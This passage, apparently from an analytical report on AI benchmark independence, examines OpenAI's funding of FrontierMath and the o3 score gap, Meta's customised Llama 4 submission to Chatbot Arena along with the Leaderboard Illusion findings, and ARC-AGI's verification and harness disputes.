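The main set has 300 problems in three tiers, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 percent of its problems.

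### What OpenAI bought, and who knew

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. OpenAI's chart, which The Decoder reproduced, showed o3 scoring 25.2 percent on FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2.0 percent. Earlier that day, Epoch had posted the fifth version of its paper, the first with a line thanking OpenAI for its support.

A month later, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and kept their problems out of emails and online editors. The post's author believed that most of them had assumed only Epoch would hold the questions and run the test.

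Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and the solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

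Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, apologised in the LessWrong discussion. He wrote that Epoch should have "negotiated harder" for the right to tell its contributors, and that they deserved to know who might have access to their work. But by Epoch's own account, even under the contract it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't say which one. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, later admitted in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had disclosed the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

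The agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems was weaker still. Besiroglu described it as verbal. Several people in the discussion urged Epoch to get it in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept its word.

Even under a ban on training, a lab could run every experimental version of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide its work on o3 or its predecessor, o1. The LessWrong author, who had passed on a rumour that it had, found the denial plausible for o3 because OpenAI had held the problems for a few months at most. The denial is still OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't cover later models.

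### How much the held-out problems protect

That January, Epoch's representatives gave conflicting accounts of the held-out set. Besiroglu wrote as though it existed, while Glazer wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch's statement supports Glazer's account, so OpenAI announced its 25 percent score before anyone had a finished set of hidden solutions to check it against.

By early 2026 the arrangement was clearer. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the split for the problems that Epoch uses in scoring:

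| Part of the test | Problems | OpenAI has the questions | OpenAI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, main part | 237 | Yes | Yes |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, main part | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | No | No |

The economist Paul Romer called the held-out set a sham. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them. He compared OpenAI to a rich student who gets the exam paper in advance and hires tutors, while the other students first see it on the day of the test.

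Romer is right that withholding solutions can't stop a company that is determined to cheat, since OpenAI could easily afford to have 53 problems solved. But that would take a deliberate decision and several people willing to keep quiet, whereas a file of ready-made solutions can get into training data through carelessness. Withholding the solutions therefore protects fairly well against accidents. The 20 hidden problems in Tier 4 meet his objection better, because OpenAI doesn't receive the questions either. Even these pass through OpenAI's computers whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model, so some trust in the company is still necessary.

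### From 25 percent to 10

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch published an independent assessment on 18 April 2025 (the date given in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*), in which the released model scored about 10 percent.

Epoch wrote the questions for both tests and OpenAI paid for them, but a different organization ran each test and published the result. The drop is too large to be explained by chance, which could shift Epoch's score by about 3.5 points either way and OpenAI's by about 6, if OpenAI used the 180 problems then in the set. The drop has four likely causes, some better supported than others.

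The released o3 was a different model from the one demonstrated in December. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised it for speed, cost and everyday use after the demonstration, Candid.Technology reported. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, also described the released one as a different model. This cause is well documented, but nobody has published how many points it accounts for.

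OpenAI also used more computing power per question. At the launch, its research chief Mark Chen attributed the score of over 25 percent to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did far more computation before answering. Business Ghana noted that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. If that figure came from a more ordinary setting, as seems likely, computing power rather than the change of model could account for almost the whole gap. Epoch's limit at the time was low enough that models kept reaching it, so in November 2025 Epoch raised it tenfold, to a million tokens per problem.

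OpenAI may have used a better harness, the software around the model, but this is undocumented. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests the possibility, though Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs. Epoch's own harness lets a model write and run Python code, but each run stops after 30 seconds and nothing carries over to the next. Such details can greatly affect scores. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives two scores for o3-mini, a smaller model than o3: 20 percent with eight tries at each problem, and 32 percent with a Python tool. The second score is higher than the one OpenAI had announced for o3.

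The set of problems had also changed. Epoch used 290 problems from a February 2025 version, while OpenAI may have used the 180 from November 2024. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 carried over and o3 failed every one of the 110 new problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or nearly 16 percent. Epoch's score was lower than that, so the new problems alone could not explain the drop.

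The differences in settings are enough to explain the gap, which some readers wrongly took as a sign that OpenAI had trained o3 on the test. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in Epoch's April test too, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in it. OpenAI could in theory have trained only the December version on the test, but nothing in the two scores suggests it.

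To look for contamination, an evaluator has to compare a model's scores on problems the lab has seen with its scores on problems the lab hasn't, using the same settings. Epoch AI did this in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. On Tiers 1–3 the model solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the held-out ones. On Tier 4 it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55 percent of them and 25 percent of those OpenAI had. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. That is mildly reassuring, but with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, a gap smaller than about 15 points can't be distinguished from chance, so a modest benefit from memorisation would go unnoticed.

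### Who runs the test now

The best score reached about 41 percent by the end of 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 38 percent on Tier 4. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a second version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42 percent. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

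Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of FrontierMath's errors. Only Epoch, OpenAI and the people Epoch chose could inspect its problems, whereas any programmer could inspect the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The errors make older scores hard to compare with newer ones. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, so a perfect mathematician might have scored as little as about 60 percent on the old version.

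Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) put the best FrontierMath score at 94 percent by September. That month OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its new model, reported 97.6 percent for that model on the corrected Tier 4 and 87.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI doesn't say who ran that test. It notes generally that it ran GPT models in its own research environment or through its API, which lets outside software send questions to a model. Epoch could have run the test through the API.

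Judging by the scores, Epoch probably did. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and 97.6 percent is 40 correct answers out of 41, while 87.8 percent is 36. OpenAI had never received all of those problems, so it could hardly have produced a score on the full set without Epoch. Epoch had hidden 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI before the correction, which removed seven private problems, so at least 13 of the hidden ones must remain. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, so it solved at least 12 that OpenAI had never been given, unless Epoch has shared more since. Those hidden problems make the score much better evidence of real ability than the 2024 score was.

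They probably stayed hidden, but this isn't certain. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of the group's donors and clients, includes a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI but doesn't specify what OpenAI saw. Epoch still describes OpenAI as having exclusive access to only a subset of the test.

Other labs have to go to Epoch for a score. When Google wanted one for a research system in 2026, Epoch entered the problems and collected the answers itself. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) explains that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, a record at the time, but without the token limit of Epoch's usual test. Google was a client in this case, as was xAI when Epoch tested its Grok 4 in 2025. xAI paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credit, but Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept control of publication.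 Epoch reported that Grok 4 had solved 2 percent of Tier 4 and that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

Sevilla conceded in 2025 that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath scores of OpenAI's own models. He promised that for future benchmarks Epoch would keep ownership, offer all labs access on equal terms and tell every contributor who was paying. Epoch has since moved to tests that have no answer key to leak. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* contains questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, and according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a program must be able to check any solution. In September 2026 Epoch added 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The number of attempts a lab makes in private matters much less on tests like these, because a correct solution is a discovery however the lab got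 it.

### When a lab owns part of the evaluator

OpenAI bought questions from Epoch but no stake in it. Meta went further in June 2025, paying about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI. Scale supplies AI labs with training data and ranks their models, which compete with Meta's, on its own private tests. The stake carried no voting rights, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work.

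Five months earlier, Scale and the non-profit Center for AI Safety had released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. Meta's purchase has little effect on that test, because the questions predate the deal and most are public, so anyone can run it. The purchase could affect Scale's rankings more, because Scale keeps the questions private, runs the models and publishes the results. A rival lab that lets Scale test an unreleased model is now showing it to a company that Meta half owns.

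In the ISO/IEC terms, Meta's non-voting shares leave Scale mostly free of Meta's control but make it harder to regard Scale as impartial. The stake also lasts longer than a contract would, because Scale can't make a shareholder sell, whereas Epoch can finish a job for OpenAI and turn down the next one. This isn't evidence that Scale has favoured Meta's models, and Meta has a reason to want the rankings to look fair, since its shares would lose value if other labs stopped trusting Scale. The deal was also public from the start, so readers could take it into account, which FrontierMath's first readers could not do with OpenAI's funding.

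### Does a lab's money disqualify a test?

If independence requires taking no money from the labs being tested, FrontierMath was never an independent benchmark, whatever Epoch did afterwards. On this strict view, a funder can have influence without ever applying pressure. OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems, then Tier 4, and in 2026 the audit and some work on *Open Problems*. If Epoch hopes for another commission, it has a reason to avoid offending OpenAI.

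Epoch still published a score for o3 that was less than half the one OpenAI, its funder, had advertised, and a very low one for xAI, which had also paid. In both cases the contract left Epoch free to publish. The trouble with FrontierMath came from other terms of the deal, which gave OpenAI ownership, exclusive access and control over when Epoch could name it as the funder. A lab can pay for a test without getting any of these. One critic on LessWrong wrote that only the concealment bothered him, not the money or OpenAI's access to the solutions.

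Charities have also funded Epoch, although lab money is usually defended on the grounds that hard tests are expensive and few others will pay for them. A commenter on LessWrong estimated the cost of FrontierMath at between $400,000 and $2 million, using advertised fees of $300 to $1,000 per problem, and Epoch says it approached several possible funders before it settled on OpenAI. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $4.1 million for its general work in April 2024, but that had to cover everything else Epoch did. Another charity, Schmidt Sciences, later paid for the pilot of *Open Problems*. Many companies could also pool payments.

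So the defence justifies taking a lab's money better than it justifies the terms OpenAI got in return. Google and xAI didn't have the questions or answers, so OpenAI's funding gives little reason to doubt Epoch's scores for their models. But a high score for an OpenAI model is convincing mainly to the extent that it comes from problems OpenAI hasn't seen. Epoch received another $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so it is now better placed to insist on keeping some problems from OpenAI.

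## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4, an outside ranking that tested unreleased versions

Visitors to Chatbot Arena make up new questions every day and judge the answers themselves, so unlike Epoch and Scale, it has no fixed set of questions to keep private. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the research group LMSYS launched it in May 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. People outside the labs write the questions, run the models and publish the ranking, but labs have had a lot of influence over which results the public sees.

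### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, shown as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting for one of the answers, calling it a tie or marking both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the platform picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model can't win on its reputation.

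A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their games. It gives each model i a positive strength π_i and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Arena then calculates the model strengths that best fit all the votes and publishes them as ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten times the strength.

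Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats model C in 200 of 300, with no ties. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so A is three times as strong as C. The formula predicts that A would beat C 75 percent of the time, even though no battle has paired them. In rating points, A is about 70 above B and 190 above C.

That prediction is reliable only if all the battles involve similar questions, and Arena's questions change. English prompts fell from over 80 percent of the total in April 2023 to about half by January 2025, so a model that Arena retired in 2023 keeps a rating based mostly on English prompts. Voters are also influenced by things other than quality. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found that voters in one type of battle favoured the answer on the left, and it added a term to the calculation to cancel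 this out.

The votes measure which answer people prefer, and people may prefer a friendly, confident answer over a correct one. A lab that wants a high rating can therefore train a model to please voters.

### The version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not the version of Maverick that people could download.

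Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to Willison (2025), LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles for people to inspect. It also added the released Maverick to the ranking, where it was in 32nd place on 12 April. The Decoder (2025) cautioned that the score differences between models were often marginal, so the fall looks larger in ranks than it would in points.

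Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Meta had used the word "experimental" in its announcement, but in the same sentence it cited the score to support a claim about value for money, and nobody could buy or download the model that earned that score.

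Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account in January 2026. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions on different tests to raise its scores. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta's AI operation, so he wasn't neutral, but he was a senior insider and the Arena submission fits his description. If he is right about the other benchmarks too, no single Llama 4 model produced all the scores in Meta's launch table.

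### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

In late April 2025, a few weeks after the Llama 4 launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested many more versions than the one it publicised. The researchers combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, a lab whose models compete in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. They disclose this, and others can check much of their data, but Cohere has a stake in the result.

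To find unreleased models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and identified the anonymous models from their answers about their own identity. They found 27 private versions from Meta, all tested shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 when Arena's separate ranking for questions about images was included. They found none from academic labs.

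The researchers also found that a few companies received most of the votes and prompts, which the public provides for free. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) together received 29.7 percent. On its busiest day, a single Google or OpenAI model could appear in 34 percent of battles, compared with at most 3.3 percent for any model from Reka, a small startup. A lab that serves its own model to Arena also sees every prompt the model receives. A developer whose model runs on another company's computers could request only 20 percent of the data involving that model.

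Old prompts are useful to a lab because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a lab could gain by training on old prompts, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

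| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly. This is good evidence that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena-like prompts without making it more knowledgeable. It doesn't show that any lab had trained this way, although the researchers think it likely.

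Finally, they found that Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, while its code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80 percent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 percent of open ones. That difference is too small to suggest much favouritism, but without retirement notices, readers couldn't tell which ratings were out of date.

### The platform's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings, with mixed success. It said it had never tested unreleased models in secret, because it had published the rules in March 2024. This is largely true, since LMSYS (2024) said a lab could test an unreleased model under an anonymous label, receive the result privately and withdraw the model. But those rules described one model at a time. In its reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that labs could test several versions, which implies that the earlier rules hadn't made this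 clear.

Arena denied favouring big labs, saying that any developer could submit as many versions as it had capacity for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That weakens the suggestion that Arena shut Cohere out, but it doesn't explain why Arena tested 27 for Meta. The policy also does little to help university groups that haven't heard of it.

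Arena disputed a figure that gave open-source models 8.8 percent of the votes, and put the share of open models at 40.9 percent. The figures differ mostly because Arena's includes open-weight models. In the published study, fully open-source models have 8.9 percent and open-weight models another 29.7 percent, for a total of 38.6 percent. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is reasonable for a popular website, but it also gives the leading labs more data.

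Arena correctly pointed out that the training experiment measured its 112 percent gain on ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, so the gain in Arena itself may differ. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena's own prompts. The gain with real voters could be much smaller.

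Cohere had secretly submitted the same model twice, and it received scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. The researchers would agree, since their argument depends on that noise, which lets a lab gain by chance alone if it can submit a model twice and keep the better score.

### How much 27 versions are worth

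To estimate the size of this gain, suppose a lab tests 27 equally good versions. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error. Assume the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The margins on Cohere's two scores, about 20 points either way, imply errors of roughly that size.

A rating chosen in advance is right on average, but the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If the lab publishes only its best score, that score will be about 20 points too high, even though Arena measured every version honestly.

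| Versions tested | Expected error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | +6 points |
| 10 | +15 points |
| 27 | +20 points |
| 50 | +22 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53 percent of battles, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

Singh and colleagues suggested larger but inconsistent effects. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. Arena rightly objected that these figures depend on how widely the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is believable, since the method above gives about 14 points if each version received 3,000 votes.

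Fresh votes shrink the error because the lab chose the version partly for its luck in the earlier votes, and that luck doesn't carry over. Errors in the new votes are as likely to be negative as positive. A standard deviation of 10 points corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes against well-matched opponents. If the chosen version then receives 1,200 fresh votes and Arena pools them with the old ones, the expected excess falls from 20 points to about 10. After 10,800 fresh votes in total, it is about 2. Discarding the old votes would remove the expected excess immediately, and the rating would then have only the ordinary uncertainty of a new one.

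Arena was therefore right that the bias disappears over time. But under its earlier rules, a score could go on the leaderboard once the model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. So the bias was largest on launch day, when the score got the most attention, and a number in a launch post doesn't change as new votes arrive.

A lab's versions also differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points as well. The best measured score will then be about 28 points above the average version, with about 14 points due to luck and 14 to a real difference in quality. Collecting new votes removes only the part due to luck. Arena defends letting labs keep the rest, arguing that a good benchmark should help them find their best model. That is fair if Arena's voters want what other users want. If they don't, the version that does best on Arena may not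 be the best one for other users.

The Llama 4 episode happened mainly because Meta publicised the rating of one model and released another. No number of new votes for the first model would have corrected the public's view of the second. Neither kind of selection fully explains the episode. The fall from second place to 32nd is probably too large to be due to luck among equally good versions.

### The rules since then

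In September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that had been tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the public version has enough fresh votes. This rule was broader than Arena's first proposal, which would have applied only to labs that had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Llama 4 problem more directly. If a lab wants a public score shortly before a model's general release, it must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the lab can't stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

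In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allowed a developer to choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The current rules also omit the sentence that allowed this.

But labs can still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version they like. According to LMArena, a codenamed model's score reaches the public ranking only if the model meets the company's own criteria for release. Arena runs the battles and calculates the rating, so the score is a third-party result, but the lab can choose which scores the public sees. If a lab tests 27 versions and releases one, the public sees only that version's score.

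Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time, but Arena has done neither. Some privacy may be justified, because labs use these tests to develop products and might stop if every failed experiment became public. Publishing only the number of versions tested would harm labs much less and would still let readers make a rough correction like the one above.

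### Customers and investors

Arena began as a research project that relied on donations. LMSYS said in 2024 that its only funding was gifts of money and computing credit with "no strings attached". The acknowledgements in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the method, name Google and Microsoft, which both build models.

In September 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations to the companies it ranks. The paid service, AI Evaluations, gives labs and other businesses detailed analysis of how users respond to a model, samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery dates. By June 2026 LMArena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Customers pay for what they use rather than a recurring fee, so an unhappy lab could presumably cut its spending quickly.

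Investors have put at least $450 million into LMArena. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026, in a round led by the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office. In October 2026 Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million round that valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. These ties are looser than Meta's 49 percent stake in Scale AI, but some of Arena's owners gain when particular labs do well.

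Arena promises to rank every public model by the same method, whatever its commercial interests. Outsiders can check part of this, because Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of the votes, but they can't see the private results.

The company also makes more of the judgments itself now. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on how they behave during longer tasks, using signs such as whether users download the finished file or ask for corrections. In September it changed its measure of how well a model responds to correction. The old measure gave no credit for getting things right the first time, which put the newest leading models at a disadvantage. The change makes sense, but it helps the labs most likely to be Arena's large customers. Arena gave its reasons when it announced the change and promised to publish past scores under the new method, which would let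 outsiders see which models gained.

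## ARC-AGI, where the test's owner keeps the questions and runs the model

Arena runs the models it ranks, but visitors supply the questions and labs can withdraw private results. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, controls more of the process. It writes the puzzles for its ARC-AGI tests, hides the ones it uses for scoring, runs the models itself and publishes the scores.

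In the first two versions of the test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grids might contain green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. The second grids are the same except that every closed outline is filled with yellow. To solve the puzzle, the test-taker fills the closed outlines in the new grid with yellow and changes nothing else.

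Most people can solve these puzzles without special knowledge. They are hard for a model because the rule is new to it, so a leaked puzzle is worth very little as a test.

The foundation divides its puzzles into three sets. Anyone can download the public set and train on it. The semi-private set, with 100 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 120 in ARC-AGI-2, is for testing commercial models. The private set is for the foundation's own competition, and very few people have access to it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2's private set that year was 24 percent. The 2026 winner reached 91.25 percent with a system that can run offline, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

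### What a verified score requires

Since November 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation has called a score "verified" only if the foundation ran the test itself on hidden puzzles. Its testing policy is to run each model once per setting, with no extra tools unless otherwise stated, and to calculate the cost from retail prices. The foundation publishes its testing software, so others can repeat the procedure on the public puzzles.

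The foundation must publish results within 30 days of finishing a test if the model is already public, and within 30 days of release if it isn't. Sponsors can't extend these deadlines. But the policy sets no deadline for a model that a lab tests but never releases. The foundation does tell labs not to use its tests as a development tool, which should discourage the kind of repeated private testing that Meta did on Arena.

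The foundation's donors include AI labs, five of which began sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3 in November 2025, according to ARC Prize. AI companies therefore helped pay for a test that would later rank their models, as OpenAI had with FrontierMath. But the terms are much better, because donors get no access to the hidden puzzles and no say over methods or timing. The foundation also discloses every donor, and board members and staff with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about testing it.

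A panel of academics reviews the policy but doesn't check every result. The foundation also doesn't always follow its own rules. The policy caps a run on the semi-private set at $10,000, but the 12 runs that the foundation published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 each cost between $17,332 and $49,791. Readers are probably still better off with those results than without them.

### o3 before and after its release

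OpenAI invited the foundation to its December 2024 announcement of o3. The foundation had run a preview of the model on the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and it tested the released model on the same set in April 2025.

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
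| Released model, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) discloses that OpenAI chose the two levels of computing used in December. The higher level used about 172 times as much computing as the lower one and scored 11.8 points higher. The foundation's latest estimate of the cost per puzzle is $4,560 at the higher level and $26 at the lower. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

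These costs are estimates because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when the foundation tested it. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the test's second version, gives the cost at the lower level as $200 per puzzle. At that price the run would have cost $20,000, twice the limit for the foundation's public leaderboard. So whether the 75.7 percent score qualified for first place depended on the price assumed for o3.

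OpenAI also told the foundation that it had trained the preview on 75 percent of the public training set. The rules allow this, and the scores come from different puzzles. Still, practice on hundreds of similar puzzles may have raised the scores. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell by how much, because the foundation had not tested a version without that training and only OpenAI could have supplied one.

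ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3, the retuned model that Epoch also tested, was not trained directly on ARC-AGI and had less computing power available. The model scored below 3 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

At high effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and it got 82 percent of those right. The foundation kept this figure off its leaderboard because the answers that came back quickly were more often correct. That was the right decision, because with 63 puzzles unanswered, the score on all 100 could have been anywhere from about 30 to 93 percent. A company with a product to launch might have been tempted to publish the 82 percent.

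The outside tests revealed the computing cost, the training on public puzzles and the drop in score after release. On FrontierMath, OpenAI and Epoch tested o3 on different sets of problems, so the gap between their scores had several possible explanations. On ARC-AGI, one evaluator used the same 100 puzzles both times, so the drop must come mostly from the model and its settings.

But the foundation couldn't make OpenAI demonstrate the model it would sell. For four months, the public had verified scores only for a version that nobody could buy. The foundation was also fairly close to OpenAI. Its staff presented the results beside OpenAI's chief executive, and it wrote that it was excited to work with the company to design future tests. OpenAI later gave it computing credit for the April tests. None of this seems to have softened the April report, which was prompt and unflattering.

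### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the median for people who completed it. A model gets 100 percent if it finishes every level in no more actions than that median.

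In July the foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a verified score of 7.8 percent. OpenAI blamed the harness, the foundation's software for running the model. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it.

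Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his reply that general settings open to every customer were fair, but harnesses built for the test were not. He saw a possible "parity issue" if each lab used different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as the settings and costs were clear.

By September the foundation was reporting scores from two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every lab and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses each lab's own features for managing a long task, including stored reasoning that the foundation can't read.

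| Model | Standard harness | With the lab's own features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run, public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

All of these scores are verified except the 38.3 percent. The last three rows come from Faisal's account of the results the foundation released on 4 December 2026.

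The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent through the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7 percent in the standard harness at maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI put the 99.9 percent score in the opening paragraph of its launch page. The number is accurate and an outsider measured it, but many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous gain. However carefully the foundation labels its scores, it can't control which one a lab puts in a headline.

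Unverified scores need more caution. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported 99 percent on the public games, using two Claude models and a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests them. If the first model scored below 80 on a game, they ran the second and kept the higher score. They disclosed this, but their figure includes best-of-two scores on games that anyone could study beforehand.

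A lab also influences verified results through when it gives the foundation access to a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the lead on ARC-AGI-3 in July with 30.2 percent, but the foundation tested it at only one effort level because of what ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) calls a "short testing window".

### Hidden puzzles on a lab's servers

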